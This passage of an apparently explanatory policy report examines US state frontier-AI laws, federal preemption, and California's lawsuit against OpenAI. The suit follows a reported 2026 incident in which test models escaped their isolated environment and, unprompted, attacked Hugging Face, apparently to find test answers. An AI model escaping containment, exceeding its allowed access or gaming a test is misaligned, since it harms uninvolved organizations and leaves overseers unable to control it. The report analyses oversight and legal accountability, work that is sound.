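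The EU excluded military and national security systems from its AI law, but none of these states excluded a whole field of activity. The national security provisions in California and New York mainly concerned sensitive information, and Colorado's mainly concerned certain contractors. A broader exclusion would have achieved little, because the US Constitution already keeps states from regulating federal security agencies.

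### The limits that federal law sets

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In 1819 the Supreme Court ruled in *McCulloch v. Maryland* that a state could not tax a national bank, and courts have since protected federal operations from state control more generally. In 1920 the Court held that Maryland could not require the driver of a government mail truck to hold a state driving licence. A state that ordered the NSA to report its AI accidents would lose in court, whether or not its statute exempted national security. Federal rules govern federal agencies' own AI.

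States have more room to regulate private contractors, who must generally obey laws that apply to everyone. But a state may not treat the federal government's contractors worse than others. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law on this ground because it made workers' compensation easier to obtain only for workers at Hanford, a federal nuclear site. California can therefore require an AI company to publish a safety framework even if the army is one of its customers. SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity exempts little that the state could have regulated. The clause on contracts probably exempts more, since a term in a federal contract does not automatically override a neutral state law.

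In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to further reduce state regulation. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought both SB 53 and the RAISE Act could conflict with this effort. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, so both laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

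The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's original law on 24 April 2026. LawFuel calls this the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department's main argument was that the law's diversity provisions violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument unrelated to national security. Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request, and legislators hurried to finish the replacement law.

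Congress could override these state laws, because a valid federal statute displaces conflicting state law, as SB 53 expressly acknowledges. Congress does not appear to have passed a general law displacing state AI rules by early December 2026. If it did, authority would pass to whichever federal body the statute named, possibly a civilian department. Under SB 53, the emergency office may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York's law has a similar provision.

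### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack with some of their safeguards reduced. Around 9 July the models broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems on their own from start to finish.

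About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI did not discover the escape until 18 or 19 July and announced it on 21 July.

Covino and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53 and the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack only if its damage is catastrophic. As far as anyone knows, the attack caused neither kind of harm.

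The break-in might also fit another SB 53 category, which requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act exempts behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could say that the break-in happened during a test, and California could answer that the test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if California had won that argument, OpenAI would have had to file little more than a short report, since the Act requires only a plain statement of what happened.

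### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under two older, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, and lawyers have used it against companies that polluted rivers or sold opioids.

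Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that the company had assured the public it monitored such tests closely, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If these figures are right, they are the strongest support for the claim that the company misled people, though the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

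Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In February, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and the company denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The only penalty under SB 53 is financial, whereas under the older laws a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

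The court orders matter more than the fines. Each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company, faces a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be considerably higher if every misleading statement to a customer counted as a violation.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also paused some of its training after the incident.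 Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. His office says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Pusateri's point about other laboratories is relevant to the nuisance claim, because a judge may hesitate to set safety standards for one company when its competitors run similar tests. It is weaker against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing. No court has ruled on either claim.

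### What federal security agencies did

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that someone had notified the FBI of the attack before OpenAI noticed its agents' activity. There is no public sign that the FBI brought a case, or that the NSA or the Pentagon took any action against OpenAI. They may have acted in secret, since criminal and intelligence investigations often leave no public trace for years.

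Former officials and security experts warned in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that old software, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI could open similar routes into government networks. But the NSA was still preparing its tests under the June executive order, which covers models nearing release but not agents running inside a company. Covino and colleagues recommended extending the order's framework to models that companies use internally, and noted that no federal rule required companies to report on such models or on incidents involving them.

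The Commerce Department, which had forced two Anthropic models offline in June, does not appear to have sent OpenAI a similar letter. Export controls would have been an awkward remedy because the danger came from OpenAI's own testing, not a foreign customer. Most of the visible political response came from civilian officials. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee requested a briefing on 31 July, members of Congress introduced bills, and Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition demanding more transparency from the company.

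### Who can act under state law

None of these state laws exempts a company solely because it is strategically important. SB 53 imposes more duties on the developers of the largest models, and the Hugging Face attack led to a civilian lawsuit even though it raised national security concerns. The public could still learn less about strategically important models, because the better a model is at hacking, the more of its risk assessment the developer can plausibly redact.

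California's attorney general also kept his authority. OpenAI's commercial research is still subject to state law even though the company does business with the Pentagon. If the case involved classified work, the federal government could ask the judge to exclude evidence under the state secrets privilege. That would be a real obstacle for Bonta, but the privilege comes from federal law and would apply equally if SB 53 had no national security clause. The larger threat to state authority is a federal statute that overrides state law.

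State laws give security agencies no power to give companies orders, but the agencies can receive information through them. California may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering any national security risk, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report safety concerns to a federal authority. The FBI or the NSA could therefore learn about a dangerous model because a civilian law required someone to report it.

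California's own capacity to respond is limited. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and his office depends on documents from OpenAI to find out what happened. A lawsuit may be enough to punish negligence and change how a company runs its tests, but it would be much too slow to stop an attack still under way. SB 53 gives no California official the power to shut down a model.
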